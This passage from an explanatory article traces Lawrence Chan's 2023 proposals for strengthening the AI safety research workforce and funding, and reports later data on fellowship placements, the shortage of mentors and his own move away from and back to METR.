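| Manifund | $1.9 million available | $6 million | $6 million |

Chan was right that new donors would come, although most of the increase came more than two years after he wrote. Coefficient Giving gave more, but its share of the total fell from roughly four-fifths by Chan's estimates, when it was called Open Philanthropy, to a little over half in the bulletin's forecast for 2026. The smaller funders on his list grew much less, so most of the money he hoped for went through other organisations.

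Governments have also begun to fund safety research. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy directed applicants to three programmes at the UK's AI Security Institute. But the largest new sources are philanthropic, and some of the money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the LTFF's managers reported that other funders wanted to help employees of AI companies give away billions of dollars. These donors could make researchers less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but some have a financial interest in the companies that researchers may need to criticise.

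## How did Chan want to strengthen the research workforce, and what happened when he tried?

Chan's five remaining projects mostly address a shortage of supervision for AI safety researchers. Chan thought the field had done very well at attracting students and other people early in their careers, but had too few senior researchers to lead teams and mentor them. Funding new researchers does little good if nobody has time to supervise them. A newcomer could learn the technical basics and even finish a first research project, then find no organisation had room for another person who needed supervision.

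Newcomers working without a mentor also had trouble finding out what people had already tried and what was worth trying next. Researchers often failed to write up their results clearly, and most subfields had no list of projects for beginners.

Chan also wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he wanted to see community-building projects that strengthened the existing community instead of recruiting large numbers of new people. This fits his diagnosis, because every recruit needs time from the same few mentors.

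### Getting research written down

Chan thought that much of the value of his work over the previous year and a half had come from helping to turn other people's projects into papers. These included a study of how a small network learns modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock), the causal scrubbing posts and a report by ARC Evals. He wasn't sure whether this was worth more than doing extra research himself. Gavin offered, on behalf of the research consultancy Arb, to write up other people's work and to mentor anyone who wanted to provide the same service. That could have eased Chan's worry that writing takes time away from research, because a specialist writer doesn't have to be a leading researcher.

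Chan's worst example of poor communication was that in 2022 the best way to understand a lot of safety research was to "hang out at lunch in Constellation". Constellation is an office in the San Francisco Bay Area that several organisations share. A visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), describes common kitchens and free breakfast, lunch and dinner.

A reader asked whether this was still true in 2023. Chan replied that things had become both better and worse. The Alignment Research Center and Redwood were publishing much more of their research, and Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat more. FAR Labs was also spreading some research that would otherwise have stayed inside Constellation. (Chan had a connection to FAR Labs, since FAR AI lists him as a board member.) But people at Constellation had tried to build more of a community there, with days for presenting unfinished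 work and extra fellowships and workshops. On balance, Chan thought the situation had improved, mainly because researchers had published a larger share of their research in 2023.

Chan's list mentions Constellation's workshops as progress on recruiting senior researchers, while his reply counts workshops there as part of the problem. Both can be true, because a workshop can recruit the people who attend, but everyone else depends on someone writing up the discussion.

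Later figures suggest that people in mentoring programmes usually do publish. Of the scholars who stayed on after MATS's spring 2024 programme, 75% published a paper, forum post or code, and 57% of these had work accepted at a conference. More than 200 people have joined the fellowship Anthropic started in early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. But Anthropic's fellows aim for a public result from the start, so these figures are a poor guide to research elsewhere.

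Chan based his research-agenda project on the example of mechanistic interpretability, because that field offered beginners plenty of project ideas and tutorials. He knew of no similar list of projects for testing dangerous capabilities or for studying models that deceptively appear to share their developers' aims. He would have started with either extracting the knowledge stored in models or training them to avoid rare but very harmful failures.

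Chan wanted people to have real research experience before writing such agendas, and he wondered whether only the best researchers in an area could contribute much. If so, writing agendas would take time from the senior people the field also needed as mentors.

By late 2026, beginners had many more public projects to look at. In December, Garg collected and analysed the project lists of the MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Anyone can learn from these lists, but the projects are mainly for people who win a place, and many fellowships accept only a few per cent of applicants.

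Blog posts could also help people learn what others knew, though Chan mainly wanted to write them for pleasure. One unfinished draft argued for related-work sections, which explain how a paper fits with earlier research. Another argued that several popular ways of adjusting a trained model are basically equivalent in theory. He expected his readers to be mostly other alignment researchers, and he didn't know how much difference his writing had made.

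### Senior recruits and the junior pipeline

The most direct way to address the shortage of senior people was to recruit more of them. Chan thought he might contribute most by returning to his PhD and organising workshops. Others could introduce interested academics to professors who already worked on safety, since a professor would be more persuasive than a junior researcher without credentials. They could also publish early results to show that a safety topic was academically respectable, or design projects that needed a lot of engineering and explain clearly why these mattered for safety. A PhD student could influence a supervisor and lab mates, ideally at a university that already had a few interested researchers.

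Chan didn't know whether recruiting senior academics was better than recruiting many more junior people. He was also unsure how useful the academics' research and mentoring would be if they worked on problems he considered less important.

For younger people, Chan rated each stage of the path into the field:

| Stage | Chan's rating in 2023 | Examples he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming interested and meeting people in the field | Great | None |
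| Learning technical skills | Fairly decent | Coding courses such as ARENA and MLAB; interpretability tutorials |
| Getting a first research placement | Mediocre | SERI MATS (later MATS), the ERA Fellowship, SPAR |
| Moving on to a full-time research job | Quite poor | None |

Chan blamed the last step mainly on a lack of mentors and research managers, and partly on a lack of projects that young researchers could do alone. He also thought many young researchers fixated on programmes with an AI safety label. Everyone who had been in the field for more than a few years had established themselves with little or no help from the current programmes, but many of these programmes were too new for those people to have used, which weakens this evidence.

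Chan therefore recommended PhDs, internships that used universities' existing supervision, and fellowships that led straight to jobs. He also wanted senior researchers to mentor more people, and MATS lists him as a mentor.

Chan used the word "cliff" for the point where someone finishes a fellowship with no job, grant or supervisor in sight. He was also concerned that insecurity pushes junior researchers towards safe choices, which makes this weak last step more serious. If he was right about that effect, better mentoring would change what people worked on as well as how many of them stayed.

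But Chan wasn't convinced that the shortage held back the most capable people, because many impressive young researchers had succeeded without anything like MATS. His evidence comes only from people who succeeded, so it leaves out equally capable people who gave up.

It is also hard to tell early on who the strongest people are. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites data Chan collected from a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later re-rated them with hindsight. The average rating changed by only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The senior researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers "below average" and the other only "somewhat above average".

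### Have newcomers found jobs since?

The evidence closest to Chan's time comes from the people who stayed on for an extension after MATS's spring 2024 programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations, which is at most two people in a cohort of 36. A third were doing independent research, so many of those who stayed in the field had no employer. Another 22% were pursuing PhDs, and 17% had not found a job. They had already completed a selective programme and an extension, so the figures fit Chan's low rating of the last step fairly well.

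Later figures look better. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it had trained 446 people and said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. In an earlier advertisement, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows have joined the company to work full-time on safety, so its programme is close to the kind Chan asked for, in which fellowships lead straight to jobs.

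Chris Clay found a similar overall figure in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which examined 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes. Around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. Clay calls this result directional, because it relied on AI tools and quick subjective judgements. The profiles also covered only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship at a similar level, and 20% of those from ERA had. Some of these people were probably stuck at the stage Chan described, though one commenter compared them to students who do several internships before choosing a career.

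A 2025 survey by MATS is less useful for employment, because its table and summary disagree about how many alumni work at safety organisations, but it is more informative about how the programme helped. The most common answer was improved research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, but 30 people mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Programmes seem to help participants partly by giving employers a reason to trust them.

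Employers need that reason because they still lack supervisors. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Even organisations with enough money had trouble growing, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few junior ones before quality suffers. They therefore hired people who needed little supervision and relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

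BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that employers struggled to find people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently. Both sets of interviews support the explanation of the bottleneck that Chan had proposed two years earlier, though neither was a quantitative survey.

Meanwhile, the number of trained newcomers is now very large. Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), expects 2,000–2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026 alone. The 80% figures come largely from established programmes, and nobody knows whether graduates of newer, shorter or remote programmes do as well. Żurek finds research managers especially scarce and points out that they don't have to be great researchers themselves. Training more managers could relieve the shortage without waiting for juniors to become senior scientists.

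AI may be making the shortage of senior people worse. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it and produce software that someone has to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Some programmes now recruit the experienced people Chan wanted. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) includes a six-week to six-month Anthropic residency for established technical leaders and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

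None of the placement figures show what would have happened without the programmes. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes, including MATS and Anthropic's, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. A programme that selects able, motivated people will have a high placement rate even if it does nothing for them. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. Even when a fellowship gets someone a job, the field gains little if the employer would otherwise have hired somebody equally good.

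Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar, so the difference in how many work in AI safety 18 months later would estimate the programme's effect. Most cohorts are too small for this, so programmes would probably have to pool their data.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get people into safety careers faster, not to find people who would never have got there. Kidd also cited a survey in which 78% of respondents thought MATS had "possibly" or "probably" been necessary for their publication. This figure is weak evidence because it combines two quite different answers and relies on participants' guesses. Kidd's account of the supply of mentors is more helpful. Mentors volunteer their time, insist on choosing their own fellows and seem much rarer than strong applicants. This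 supports Chan's view of what limits the pipeline.

The proposed comparison still wouldn't settle Chan's doubt about the most able people, because it measures the effect on borderline applicants. A commenter who had worked with another training programme, ML4Good, said it ran mostly for its three best participants, who often achieved more than all the others combined. Replying to someone else's similar point, Thomas-Walters argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If both are right, a programme may make the least difference to its most impressive alumni.

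Chan's workforce projects also do not address a shortage of people for non-research work, which others have since emphasised. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025) argues that most programmes select and train researchers, although advocacy and running organisations are more neglected. Żurek likewise finds few programmes for people who could manage operations or build up the field. Chan had argued for giving such work more credit, but his projects for newcomers aimed almost entirely to turn them into researchers.

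### Chan's year away from METR

Chan left ARC Evals in October 2023, about six weeks after publishing his list of nine projects, and stayed involved with the Long-Term Future Fund. Over the next ten months he tried at least two of the projects. He worked on ambitious interpretability, including the research on compact proofs, and helped finish and write papers, some for METR.

He also organised a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which he joked counted as recruiting senior academics "if you squint". The room became so full that fire rules kept people out, and those who got in mostly liked the workshop. But Chan wasn't sure how much it had done for AI safety. The turnout shows that researchers were interested in interpretability, but the subject was already popular, and a full room doesn't show that anyone changed what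 they worked on.

Chan rejoined METR in August 2024. In his later review of the post, he called leaving a mistake, although he thought the decision had made sense given what he knew at the time. He had undervalued METR's resources and how much he could do there.

If he rewrote the 2023 list for himself, Chan would make two changes. He would replace recruiting senior academics with work on AI policy through the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries set up to study and test advanced AI. He would also write posts that teach, rather than blog posts in general, so that more people in the field share the same basic knowledge. The first change would partly fill the list's gap on governance. The second is closer to his original concern that people could learn important things only by talking to the right researchers.

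But Chan said that, realistically, he would have told his past self to stay and make better use of his position, and given him a list of projects to do at METR. That judgement was about his own options and doesn't show that the field had enough senior academics or clear papers. He also had an unusually good job to give up, so a researcher without one would have had less to lose by trying the same projects.

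In 2026, Chan published several posts of the kind he had wished for. Writing as LawrenceC, he explained how a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues had arguably ended the classical theory of deep learning, and how a 2019 paper further undermined it. He reviewed a newer paper's argument that a scientific theory of deep learning would emerge, and was sceptical of the stronger versions of that claim. He also examined a claim to have worked out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters.

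Chan's LessWrong profile lists Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, as his current workplace and METR as a previous one. The office's AI work includes serious safety incidents, cyber defence and the risks of AI that companies use internally, according to *Michael Chen*, MATS's profile of an adviser at the office who also used to work at METR.
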